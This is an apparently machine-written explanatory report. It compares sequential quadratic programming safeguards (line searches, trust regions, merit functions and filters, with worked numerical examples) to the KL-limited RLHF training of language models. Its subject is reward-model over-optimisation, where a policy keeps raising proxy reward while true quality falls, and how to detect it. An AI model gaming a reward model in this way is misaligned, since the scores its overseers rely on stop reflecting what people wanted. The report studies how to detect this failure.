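# Trust regions, line searches and reward-model over-optimisation: what sequential quadratic programming suggests about detecting it

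## What is being compared, and what do the terms mean?

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) is a family of numerical methods for minimising a smooth function of many variables subject to constraints. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Both methods build a simpler approximation of a target that is awkward to optimise directly, then optimise the approximation instead. Both can fail when the optimiser reaches a region where the approximation and the target disagree, and continues to improve the approximate objective without improving the target.

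SQP became popular in the late 1970s, and its users have well-tested rules for detecting this failure and backing out of it. RLHF has no rules as well established. Whether the SQP rules carry over depends on which parts of SQP correspond to which parts of RLHF, so the terms need defining first.

### One iteration of SQP

Take a function $f(x)$, where $x$ is a list of numbers (the dimensions of a bridge, say) and $f$ is the cost. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of slopes, one for each number in $x$. The Hessian is the square table of second derivatives, and it describes curvature: how fast the slopes themselves change as $x$ moves. Together they give a local quadratic model of $f$, which predicts the function's value after a step $d$:

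$$f(x+d) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)^T d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^T \nabla^2 f(x)\, d.$$

A constraint is a condition that the answer must satisfy, such as a minimum load for the bridge, and is written $g(x) \ge 0$. The Lagrangian combines the objective and constraints into one function, $L(x,u) = f(x) - u^T g(x)$. Each multiplier in $u$ measures how much the best achievable $f$ would improve if we loosened its constraint slightly.

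Schittkowski and Yuan (2010), in *Sequential Quadratic Programming Methods*, set out the iteration in its basic form. At the current point $x_k$, with a matrix $B_k$ that approximates the Hessian of the Lagrangian, the method solves

$$\min_d \ \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^T B_k d + \nabla f(x_k)^T d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla g(x_k)^T d + g(x_k) \ge 0.$$

The subproblem has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, so standard software can solve it easily. Its solution $d_k$ is the step. The method moves to $x_{k+1} = x_k + d_k$, takes the subproblem's multipliers as its new estimate of $u$, and builds a new model there. The matrix comes from the Lagrangian rather than from $f$ alone because linearising the constraints discards their curvature, and the multiplier terms restore it. Most codes never compute second derivatives. They start with the identity matrix and improve it using the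 changes in gradient from one point to the next.

An example that can be worked by hand shows the whole cycle. The problem is to minimise $x_1 + x_2$ on the circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2 = 0$, and the solution is $(-1,-1)$. Because the constraint is an equality, the subproblem's constraint is too. The method starts at $(-2, 0)$ with $B$ equal to the identity matrix. There, the objective's gradient is $(1,1)$, the constraint's value is 2 and its gradient is $(-4,0)$, so the subproblem is to minimise $d_1 + d_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1^2 + d_2^2)$ subject to $-4d_1 + 2 = 0$. The constraint gives $d_1 = 0.5$, and minimising over $d_2$ then gives $d_2 = -1$. The method moves to $(-1.5, -1)$, which reduces its distance from the solution from 1.41 to 0.5.

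Under the straightened constraint, the violation at the new point would be zero, but the true violation is $2.25 + 1 - 2 = 1.25$. For this constraint, the error equals the squared length of the step, so halving the step would have quartered the error. A second iteration with the same matrix lands near $(-1.06, -1.04)$ and reduces the violation to 0.20.

The method converges very fast close to a solution. Schittkowski and Yuan show that, with equality constraints and the exact Hessian of the Lagrangian, it is Newton's method applied to the conditions that hold at an optimum. *Sequential Quadratic Programming*, an online NEOS Guide page, states that fast convergence is guaranteed only if the starting point and multiplier estimates are close enough to the right ones. Elsewhere, a step can go beyond the region where its quadratic model is accurate, so working codes add safeguards. A line search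 keeps the direction of the step and shortens it. A trust region limits the length of the step in advance, $\|d\| \le \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the radius. Either way, the code scores the new point with a merit function, a single number that combines the objective with the amount of constraint violation.

### Training a language model against a reward model

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every response $y$ it might give to a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, such a rule of behaviour is usually called a policy. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the classic pipeline in three stages.

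In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developers train the model to imitate example answers. The resulting model is the starting point for later training and usually also the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, from which they measure all later movement. In the second stage, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, Lambert gives roughly 10,000 examples for the first stage, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

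By 2026, the leading models go through many rounds of training, and a program can often check answers in mathematics or code, so no learned score is needed. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. But *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, still describes the three-stage sequence as common at large scale. The comparison with SQP makes most sense for this sequence, because the reward model and the optimiser that maximises it are separate.

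The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of a response, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, which rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

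The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the true reward is the quality that score is meant to represent. The comparison centres on the reward error, which is the true reward of a response minus its proxy reward. This difference is meaningful only when both rewards have the same zero, for instance after setting the reference policy's average of each to zero on every prompt.

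Over-optimisation is training past the point where further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets higher scores from the reward model on new prompts as well as old ones, but those scores no longer reflect what people wanted. Testing on held-out prompts with the same reward model would therefore not detect the problem.

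### Measuring how far a policy has moved

SQP measures a step with ordinary length. For policies the standard yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

To estimate the KL divergence in practice, one draws responses from the trained policy, takes the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each is under that policy than under the reference policy, and averages the results. The unit is the nat, and identical policies are 0 nats apart. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives an exact formula for a simple case, in which someone draws responses from a distribution until one falls in a chosen set, and keeps that one. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the original is minus the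 logarithm of the set's original probability. So if a reference policy answers with a bulleted list one time in ten, redrawing until a bulleted list appears gives a KL divergence of $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats.

The order of the two distributions matters. In the bulleted-list case, the reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi)$, is infinite because the new policy never gives the kind of response that the reference policy gives nine times in ten.

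Trainers usually charge for KL divergence instead of forbidding it outright. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts, where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that, for a suitable multiplier, this is the Lagrangian form of a trust-region problem: maximise proxy reward within a fixed KL distance of the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ is then the multiplier on the distance limit, just as $u$ was the price of a constraint in SQP.

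The objective has an exact solution, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses as its model of a trained policy. This solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Small scoring errors can therefore have large effects. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward model that overrates one response by 0.5 makes that response $e^5$ (about 148) times more likely, relative to the others, than it should be.

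### Lining the two up

| Part | In SQP | In reward-model training |
|---|---|---|
| What one wants to improve | The true function | The true reward, averaged over the policy's responses |
| What one optimises instead | The local quadratic model | The reward model |
| The move | A step from $x_k$ to $x_{k+1}$ | A policy update from one checkpoint to the next |
| The limit on the move | The trust-region radius | A limit on KL divergence, or a price for it |
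| The check on the move | The true function's value at the new point | Fresh human judgement of the new policy's responses |

The move and its limit correspond fairly well in the two settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains the KL penalty in terms an SQP user would recognise, as a way to keep the policy near the one whose samples trained the reward model so that the scores stay accurate. The two models correspond much less closely. SQP builds its quadratic from derivatives at the current point and rebuilds it after every accepted step. A reward model is trained on a finite batch of human comparisons, and it typically stays fixed while the policy takes many steps away from the responses those people saw.

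In SQP, the check takes one more evaluation of $f$, which is often practical. Checking a reward model can require an expert's time, as in the examples of a true reward that Dandapanthula and colleagues give, which are a physician's review of a drafted clinical note and a lawyer's verification of a legal brief. The table has no row for SQP's constraints because the basic RLHF objective has no separate requirements that correspond to them.

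SQP conventionally minimises and policy training maximises, so "improvement" here means either a decrease in $f$ or an increase in reward. A "large deviation" is a move far from where the model was built. The term does not refer here to large deviations theory, the branch of probability that deals with the chances of rare events.

### Has anyone drawn this comparison before?

No published work seems to compare sequential quadratic programming (SQP) and reward models directly, though several papers come close. This report therefore combines two literatures, one on numerical optimisation and one on training from preferences.

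The closest work is probably *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025). They periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, or blend the two at every step, and say that the process "resembles Trust Region (TR) optimization methods". SQP also moves the centre of the region along with the iterate. But they work with methods such as DPO, which have no explicit reward model to check, and they replace the reference policy on a fixed schedule, whereas a trust-region algorithm would first check whether the last stretch of training had helped.

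Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, keep the reward model and write RLHF as reward maximisation inside a KL trust region. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) comes closest to the algebra of SQP. It expands the expected reward to first order and the KL penalty to second order, which leaves a linear term plus a quadratic one, much like the SQP subproblem. The resemblance is partly superficial because the curvature comes from the penalty and not from the true reward. The derivation also assumes ideal reward learning, so it leaves out the reward-model error that this report is about.

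The SQP-style acceptance test has also been applied to other problems. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) measures how well the objective agrees with its surrogate at a proposed policy, and uses the result to accept or reject the policy and resize the trust region. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) compares actual with predicted reductions in risk when deploying a predictor changes the data it is later applied to. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) addresses the same gap in materials and molecular design, between a score that is easy to compute and a true value that is hard to obtain. Under its rule, predictions can be used freely to propose candidates, but every certified conclusion must rest on true evaluations.

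## How does SQP go wrong when a step outruns its quadratic model?

In the circle example, SQP's steps were short enough that the model's errors stayed small, and later iterations could correct them. On a longer step, the error can be bigger than the improvement the method is seeking. The length at which this happens depends on how the true function behaves away from the current point, and the quadratic model contains no information about that.

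### How fast the model's error grows

A function has a Lipschitz continuous gradient if some constant $\gamma_L$ limits how fast the gradient can change: a move of length $\|s\|$ changes it by at most $\gamma_L\|s\|$. A second constant, $\gamma_Q$, limits how fast the Hessian can change in the same way. Gould and Leyffer, in *An Introduction to Algorithms for Nonlinear Optimization*, give the two error bounds that follow from Taylor's theorem. For a linear model $m_L$, built from the value and gradient alone,

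$$|f(x+s) - m_L(x+s)| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma_L \|s\|^2,$$

and for a quadratic model $m_Q$ that also has the exact Hessian,

$$|f(x+s) - m_Q(x+s)| \le \tfrac{1}{6}\gamma_Q \|s\|^3.$$

Halving the step divides the first bound by four and the second by eight.

Most SQP codes have an exact gradient but only an approximation $B$ to the true Hessian $H$. The textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods* gives the error of such a model as the order of the step squared. The error is at most $\tfrac12\|H-B\|\,\|s\|^2 + \tfrac16\gamma_Q\|s\|^3$, and the first term dominates on short steps. A quadratic model with the wrong curvature can therefore lose the benefit of the cubic bound.

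Both bounds guarantee that the model is accurate close enough to the current point. How close is close enough depends on the constants in the bounds, which Gould and Leyffer remark are rarely known. The value, gradient and Hessian at one point don't determine these constants, because many functions share all three but curve differently further away.

### A full step that makes things worse

Without constraints, the SQP step with an exact Hessian is the Newton step, which goes straight to the minimum of the quadratic model. For one variable it is $d = -f'(x)/f''(x)$. MSU's *Worksheet 5-1*, an exercise from a Michigan State University course, applies it to

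$$f(x) = \sqrt{1+x^2}.$$

The graph of $f(x)=\sqrt{1+x^2}$ is a smooth bowl with a minimum of 1 at $x=0$, and its sides straighten as they rise. The slope is $x/f(x)$ and the curvature is $1/f(x)^3$. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives $x f(x)^2 = x(1+x^2)$, so the full step sends $x$ to $x - x(1+x^2) = -x^3$.

From 0.5, the method goes to −0.125, then to 0.002, then to within a hundred-millionth of the minimum. From 1, it alternates between −1 and 1 forever. From 2, it jumps to −8, then to 512, then to about −134 million.

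At $x=2$ the function's value is 2.24, its slope is 0.894 and its curvature is only 0.089, compared with 1 at the bottom of the bowl. Because the curvature is so small, the quadratic model keeps falling for 10 units, to a minimum of −2.24 at $x=-8$. That is a predicted fall of 4.47, but $f$ is never below 1, so no step from here could reduce it by more than 1.24. The true value at −8 is 8.06, a rise of 5.83.

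Shorter steps from the same point show where the model stops being useful:

| Step from $x=2$ | Model's prediction | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.800 | 1.803 | 0.003 |
| −1 | 1.386 | 1.414 | 0.028 |
| −2 | 0.626 | 1.000 | 0.374 |
| −4 | −0.626 | 2.236 | 2.862 |
| −10 | −2.236 | 8.062 | 10.298 |

A step of −2 would have landed exactly on the minimum, but the model still slopes downhill there.

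The error grows by a factor of about 136 between steps of −0.5 and −2, although the second step is only four times longer and a cube law would give 64. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound's constant has to cover the fastest change in curvature anywhere along the path. The curvature of this function changes at a rate of 0.11 per unit at $x=2$ and 0.86 near $x=0.5$, which the shorter step doesn't reach. Extrapolating from the error at −0.5 by the cube law is therefore too optimistic, and gives about half the true error at −2. The guaranteed bound is very pessimistic here. With a constant of 0.86, it is 143 for the full step, fourteen times the actual error.

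The size of the predicted improvement is no help either. For this function, the full step's predicted fall is $\tfrac12 x^2\sqrt{1+x^2}$, while the largest possible fall is $\sqrt{1+x^2}-1$. These are reasonably close at $x=0.5$ (0.140 and 0.118) but far apart at $x=8$ (258 and 7). The model overestimates the possible improvement more as the starting point gets further from the minimum, so the largest predicted improvements come from the worst steps.

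Convexity, which means that a function's curvature is never negative, does not prevent this failure. Colorado State University's *homework 03* gives another convex function, $x\arctan x - \tfrac12\ln(1+x^2)$, on which full Newton steps converge only from within an interval around the minimum. The interval ends at about 1.39, where a step only changes the sign of $x$. From 2, the method goes to −3.5 and then to 14. A line search or a trust region would shorten these steps until the true function fell.

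### Negative curvature

The quadratic model had a minimum in those examples. If the curvature is negative, the model has no minimum and the subproblem is unbounded, because longer steps lower the predicted value without limit.

The function $f(x) = -1/(1+x^2)$, suggested in the same Colorado homework, has a single dip and flattens out on both sides. Its curvature is positive only for $x$ between about −0.58 and 0.58. At $x=1$ the value is −0.5, the slope is 0.5 and the curvature is −0.5, so the model is $-0.5 + 0.5d - 0.25d^2$. At $d=-100$ the model predicts about −2,550, although the function never goes below −1. The Newton formula still gives a step, $d=+1$, because it solves for the point where the model is flat, whether that point is a minimum or a maximum. Here it is a maximum, so the method moves uphill to $x=2$.

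With equality constraints, the curvature of $B$ matters only along directions that the linearised constraints leave free. Gould and Leyffer show that the subproblem is unbounded if $B$ curves downwards along any of these directions, which is common early in a run. Gould and Toint (1999) say in *SQP methods for large-scale nonlinear programming* that the curvature along the SQP step is likely to be non-negative near a solution, but that there is little reason to expect this far from one.

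The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with a positive definite matrix, one whose quadratic curves upwards in every direction. Gould and Leyffer describe three ways to modify an exact Hessian:

- Split the matrix into its separate curvatures (its eigenvalues), replace the negative ones with their absolute values, and raise any that are too close to zero. This can be expensive for large problems.
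- Add the same amount to every curvature, just enough to make the smallest one positive. This is cheaper, but one very negative curvature can spoil the rest. If the curvatures are 1 and −100, adding 101 turns them into 102 and 1, and the step along the first direction shrinks to about a hundredth of what it should be.
- Start factorising the matrix as though it were positive definite, and alter the factors where the factorisation would otherwise fail. Gould and Leyffer call this a good compromise.

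Quasi-Newton codes build $B$ from changes in the gradient and update it so that it has no negative curvature. The standard update, BFGS, keeps $B$ positive definite as long as the slope along the last step increased. The slope decreases when the true curvature is negative, so Schittkowski and Yuan require the curvature used in the update to be at least a fifth of what the old matrix gives for that step. The new matrix then curves upward along the step, even though the function may curve downward there.

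These repairs make the subproblem solvable without making it accurate. At $x=0.6$, just outside the region of positive curvature, the dip function has slope 0.649 and curvature −0.064. Replacing the curvature with +0.064 gives a quadratic whose minimum is 10.2 units away, at $x=-9.6$. The predicted fall is 3.3, but the true function rises from −0.74 to −0.01. Gould and Leyffer sympathise with readers who find the requirement of positive curvature unnatural, since the matrix that $B$ is meant to approximate usually has some negative curvature. Trust-region methods can use that matrix as it is, because the limit on step length keeps the subproblem bounded.

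### Constraints that conflict only after linearising

SQP replaces the constraints with linear approximations, which can be inconsistent even when the original constraints can all be satisfied together. The subproblem then has no solution.

Suppose that $x$ must satisfy $x \le 1$ and $x^2 \ge 4$, so the feasible points are $x \le -2$. Linearising the second constraint at $x=1$ gives $-3 + 2d \ge 0$, so the step $d$ must be at least 1.5, but the first constraint requires $d \le 0$. No step satisfies both, because the tangent at $x=1$ leads towards the solutions with $x \ge 2$, which the first constraint rules out. The same happens at every positive starting point, while any negative starting point gives a consistent subproblem.

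A trust region can cause the same trouble by itself. At the point $(-2,0)$ in the circle example, the linearised constraint requires $d_1 = 0.5$, so no step within a radius of 0.25 can satisfy it. Shrinking the radius is the normal response to a bad step, but it can leave the subproblem with no feasible solution.

One remedy is to require only part of the correction. Schittkowski and Yuan describe a version that divides the step in two. The first part reduces the linearised violation using a fixed share of the trust-region radius, and the second reduces the model of the objective without undoing that reduction. On the circle, with a trust-region radius of 0.25 and a share of 0.8, the first part is 0.2 along $x_1$ and the second is −0.15 along $x_2$, so the step ends at $(-1.8, -0.15)$. The violation falls from 2 to 1.26, and the objective worsens slightly, from −2 to −1.95.

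*A Robust Trust Region Method for Constrained Nonlinear Programming Problems* (Burke, 1992) shows that scaling all the corrections down by a common factor doesn't always work. Its example has two equations in one unknown, $x = 0$ and $1 - e^x = 0$, which both hold at $x = 0$. Linearised at $x = 1$, the first requires a step of −1 and the second a step of −0.63. Halving both corrections gives −0.5 and −0.32, which still disagree. The steps match only when the factor is zero, and then the method doesn't move. Scaling also fails on the constraints $x \le 1$ and $x^2 \ge 4$.

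A more dependable remedy, often called elastic mode, is to let the step violate the linearised constraints and penalise the violation in the objective. The subproblem then always has a feasible step. Gould and Leyffer note that, with a large enough penalty weight and trust-region radius, its solution is the ordinary SQP step whenever the linearised constraints are consistent. On Burke's equations, an elastic step from $x=1$ goes to 0.37, and later steps continue towards zero.

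The elastic method does less well on the other example. Suppose the penalty on constraint violation is so large that the objective hardly matters. From $x=1$ the elastic step goes to 2.5, where the linearised second constraint holds, and the next two steps go to 2.05 and 2.0006. At $x=2$ the total violation is 1 and increases in both directions, so the method stops there and never finds the points that satisfy both constraints, $x \le -2$. Gould and Toint warn that penalty functions can have false solutions of this sort, usually at points where the violation is smaller than anywhere nearby.

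Feasibility restoration goes further by temporarily ignoring the objective and reducing the constraint violation until the ordinary subproblem is solvable again. In this example it would meet the same obstacle at $x=2$. Burke's own algorithm allows for this. It looks for the best objective value among the points that violate the constraints least, and its convergence theory doesn't assume that the constraints can be satisfied. A point like $x=2$ is therefore a valid place to stop, called a "nonfeasible stationary point". A local method can do little more, since it would have to search on the far side of zero to find the solutions there.

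### Bad multiplier estimates

The curvature in an SQP subproblem also depends on the multipliers, because the Hessian of the Lagrangian is the objective's Hessian minus each constraint's Hessian times its multiplier. A poor multiplier estimate therefore gives the wrong curvature, even when every derivative is exact.

The circle example makes this easy to see, since its objective, $x_1 + x_2$, has no curvature at all. Everything comes from the constraint, and the Hessian of the Lagrangian is $-2u$ times the identity matrix. At the solution the multiplier is −0.5, which gives exactly the identity matrix, so the example began with the ideal curvature. Here is the first step from $(-2,0)$ again, with other estimates of $u$:

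| Multiplier estimate | Curvature | Step in $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 10 | −0.1 |
| −0.5 (correct) | 1 | −1 |
| −0.05 | 0.1 | −10 |
| 0 | 0 | unbounded |

The linearised constraint fixes the step in $x_1$ at 0.5 in every case. With an estimate of −0.05, the method moves to $(-1.5,-10)$, and the constraint violation rises from 2 to about 100. With an estimate of zero, a natural first guess, the subproblem has no solution.

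Schittkowski and Yuan stress that a code must improve the multipliers together with the variables to keep Newton's fast convergence. In the original example, the first subproblem returns an estimate of −0.375, three quarters of the correct value. Another option is to use the multipliers that come closest to balancing the gradients at the current point. At $(-2,0)$ this gives −0.25, which produces half the correct curvature and a step of −2 in $x_2$. That step is too long, but much better than the steps produced by estimates of −0.05 or zero. Both kinds of estimate become reliable near the solution, where SQP is least likely to go wrong.

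### What the subproblem's solution can't reveal

When a subproblem is unbounded or inconsistent, the solver at least stops, and the code can switch to a remedy. But the fault may be only in the model. For example, the linearised constraints can conflict even when the true constraints don't. Once the code has changed the model's Hessian matrix or relaxed the constraints, the solver returns an ordinary solution again.

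The worst steps here were all exact minima of their subproblems: the jump from 2 to −8, the jump from 0.6 to −9.6 after the curvature changed sign, and the move to $(-1.5,-10)$ with a poor multiplier. Solving the subproblems more accurately would therefore have produced the same steps. Each step also satisfied any linearised constraints, and its quadratic model predicted a clear improvement. Detecting the errors required evaluating the true functions at the new points.

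## How do line searches and trust regions catch a bad step?

Working SQP codes evaluate the true functions at each proposed point before moving there. If the improvement is too small, they reject the point and try a shorter step. Kiessling, Leyffer and Vanaret (2024), in *A Unified Funnel Restoration SQP Algorithm*, describe this as two nested loops. The outer loop moves from one accepted point to the next, and the inner loop proposes points until one is acceptable. Line searches and trust regions differ in how the inner loop chooses the next point to propose.

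### A backtracking line search

A line search keeps the direction $d$ that the subproblem gave and varies only the distance. It tries the full step, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on. Without constraints, it stops at the first fraction $\alpha$ that satisfies the Armijo condition:

$$f(x+\alpha d) \le f(x) + \rho\,\alpha\,\nabla f(x)^T d.$$

The term $\alpha\nabla f(x)^T d$ is the change in $f$ that would result if the slope at $x$ stayed constant, and it is negative for a downhill direction. The condition therefore requires the step to achieve at least a fixed share $\rho$ of this predicted fall. Exler (2013), in *New Trust Region SQP Methods for Continuous and Integer Optimization*, takes $\rho$ between 0 and ½. On an exactly quadratic function, the full step to the minimum achieves half of the predicted fall, so a $\rho$ above ½ would reject it.

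For $f(x)=\sqrt{1+x^2}$, starting again from $x=2$ with $\rho = 0.1$, the full step is −10. The slope is 0.894, so the predicted fall over the full step is 8.94. To be accepted, the step must lower $f$ by at least a tenth of that, 0.89, but it raises $f$ by 5.83. The half step, to −3, must lower $f$ by 0.45 but raises it by 0.93. The quarter step, to −0.5, must lower $f$ by 0.22 and lowers it by 1.12, so the search stops there.

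A line search that accepts any decrease in $f$ can fail to reach the minimum. For example, the points 2, −1.5, 1.25, −1.125 and so on, each half as far beyond ±1 as the last, lower $f$ every time. But they end up jumping between the neighbourhoods of −1 and 1, and $f$ approaches 1.41 instead of its minimum of 1. The Armijo condition rejects the second move, from −1.5 to 1.25, because it lowers $f$ by only 0.20 and the condition requires 0.23.

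The search tries the longest step first because, according to course notes from the University of Washington, Newton's method needs full steps to converge fast near a solution.

### Merit functions and the penalty weight

With constraints, a step can lower the objective simply by breaking them, so the search applies its test to a merit function. A common choice is

$$P(x) = f(x) + \sigma \times (\text{total constraint violation}),$$

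where $\sigma$ is the penalty weight. Exler notes that the solution of the constrained problem is also a minimum of $P$ once $\sigma$ is at least as large as the largest multiplier at the solution, ignoring signs.

In the circle example (minimise $x_1+x_2$ on $x_1^2+x_2^2=2$), the multiplier is −0.5, so the weight must be at least 0.5. With a weight of 0.25, the lowest point of $P$ is $(-2,-2)$, where the violation is 6, so a line search that works correctly would still lead to the wrong point.

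Too large a weight can instead make the line search shorten a good step. From the point $(-1.41, 0)$ on the circle, the SQP step is −1 along $x_2$, which reduces the distance to the solution from 1.08 to 0.41. The step lowers the objective by 1 and creates a constraint violation of 1. With a weight of 0.6, $P$ falls by 0.4 and the line search accepts the full step. With a weight of 10, $P$ rises by 9, and the line search cuts the step to a sixteenth of its length before accepting it.

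Nobody knows the multiplier at the solution in advance, so codes adjust the weight as they go. Gomes explains why this is difficult in *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm That Combines Merit Function and Filter Ideas*. The objective and the violation usually have different meanings and units, so a starting weight is hard to choose. If the weight on violation then grows slowly, the code may take many iterations to satisfy the constraints. If it grows quickly, the iterates have to stay almost feasible, and the steps become short even far from the solution.

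### Filters

A filter avoids the weight by keeping the two goals separate. Fletcher, Gould and colleagues (2003), in *Global Convergence of a Trust-Region SQP-Filter Algorithm for General Nonlinear Programming*, define it as a list of pairs, each made up of the constraint violation and objective value at an earlier iterate. The code rejects a new point if some pair on the list is at least as good on both counts. In practice, the new point has to beat each pair by a small margin on at least one count, which stops the code from accepting a series of negligible improvements. IPOPT, a widely used open-source solver, combines a filter with a line search.

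Gomes argues that filters are too tolerant because they can accept a step that slightly improves the objective or the violation but makes the other much worse. The same problem can occur with a larger improvement. In the circle example, a poor multiplier estimate sent the method from $(-2,0)$ to $(-1.5,-10)$, where the violation is about 100. A filter containing only the starting pair would accept this step because the objective fell from −2 to −11.5. A merit function with a weight of 0.6 would reject it because $P$ rises from −0.8 to about 49. The filter algorithm that Exler describes therefore starts with an upper limit on violation. Kiessling and colleagues replace the filter's list of pairs with a single limit on violation, called a "funnel", which can only tighten during the run.

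### A trust-region iteration

Each iteration of a trust-region method has four parts:

1. Minimise the quadratic model subject to $\|d\| \le \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the current radius.
2. Evaluate the true function at $x+d$ and compute the actual-to-predicted ratio.
3. Move to $x+d$ if the ratio is high enough, and otherwise stay at $x$.
4. Change the radius according to the ratio.

For a model $m$ of a function $f$, the ratio is

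$$r = \frac{f(x) - f(x+d)}{m(0) - m(d)}.$$

In constrained problems, the merit function replaces $f$, and $m$ models the merit function. The denominator is positive unless the model predicts no improvement, so a negative ratio means the true function got worse.

Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues give 0.10 and 0.75 as typical thresholds in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*. The radius shrinks below 0.10, grows above 0.75, and stays about the same in between. Their version accepts any step that lowers $f$. The textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods* uses ¼ and ¾, and also requires the step to have reached the edge of the region before the radius grows, because the radius didn't limit a shorter step.

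A ratio of 2 or 3 would also mean that the model was inaccurate, but the objective would have decreased two or three times as much as predicted. Alexandrov and colleagues don't shrink the region in that case, because they care about predicting decrease rather than about the model's accuracy in general.

Here is the $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ example with a starting radius of 10, halved after each failure. A negative fall is a rise.

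| From | Step | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −10 | 4.47 | −5.83 | −1.30 | Reject, halve the radius |
| 2 | −5 | 3.35 | −0.93 | −0.28 | Reject, halve the radius |
| 2 | −2.5 | 1.96 | 1.12 | 0.57 | Accept, keep the radius |
| −0.5 | 0.625 | 0.140 | 0.110 | 0.79 | Accept |

The last row shows a full step, because the model's minimum now lies well inside the region. The next full step has a ratio of 0.99, and from there the method converges as fast as plain Newton.

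Starting from $x=2$, backtracking by halves tried the same three points. With one variable, the two methods' steps can differ only in length, and here both methods shorten the step in the same way. With more variables, shrinking the trust region usually changes the step's direction too, because the method solves the subproblem again under the tighter limit, which takes extra computation. Kiessling and colleagues note that a line search doesn't have to solve a new subproblem after a failed step, but that its shortened step is usually not the best one of that length.

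A trust region can also use negative curvature. At $x=1$ on the function $-1/(1+x^2)$, the Newton formula sent the method uphill. With a radius of 2, the trust-region step is −2. The quadratic model predicts a fall of 2, but the function doesn't fall at all, since it has the same value at −1 as at 1. Halving the radius gives a step of −1, for which the model predicts a fall of 0.75. The actual fall is 0.5, and the step lands exactly on the minimum.

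### Finding a safe length without knowing the curvature

Line searches and trust regions find a workable step length by trial, without using the constants in the quadratic model's error bounds. This works because they can evaluate the true function at each trial point.

The constants still matter in the proof that the trials come to an end. A lemma in the University of Oxford's *Methods for local unconstrained optimization* shows that if the gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$, every fraction up to

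$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{(1-\rho)\,|\nabla f(x)^T d|}{L\,\|d\|^2}$$

satisfies the Armijo condition. For $\sqrt{1+x^2}$, $L$ is 1. From $x=2$ with $\rho=0.1$, the formula gives 0.08, so any step up to 0.8 units long is certain to pass. Halving must therefore stop after at most four cuts, when the step is 0.625. In fact it stopped after two, with a step three times longer than the guaranteed length. A code that knew $L$ and relied on the guarantee alone would have been more timid.

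The original paper, Armijo's *Minimization of Functions Having Lipschitz Continuous First Partial Derivatives* (1966), proves that repeatedly halving the step works for steepest descent. It also notes the advantage that the rule doesn't require the value of the Lipschitz constant. An earlier method by Goldstein needed a bound on the Hessian.

The trust-region ratio behaves similarly. From $x=2$, a step of 1 has a ratio of 0.97 and a step of 0.5 has a ratio of 0.99. The ratio approaches 1 as the step shrinks because the model matches the function's value and slope at the current point, so its error shrinks faster than the predicted fall. Alexandrov and colleagues rely on the same matching when they apply the test to engineering models that aren't quadratic.

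Each trial requires one evaluation of the true function. This takes almost no time if the function is a formula, but Exler works on engineering problems in which a single evaluation means running a simulation for minutes, hours or even days.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Gleich (2025), in *Convergence of Backtracking Line Search*, summarises a standard theorem that the gradient tends to zero in the unconstrained case. The theorem assumes that the gradient is Lipschitz continuous and that the points where the objective is no higher than its starting value form a bounded set. The search directions must also point clearly downhill and have reasonable lengths.

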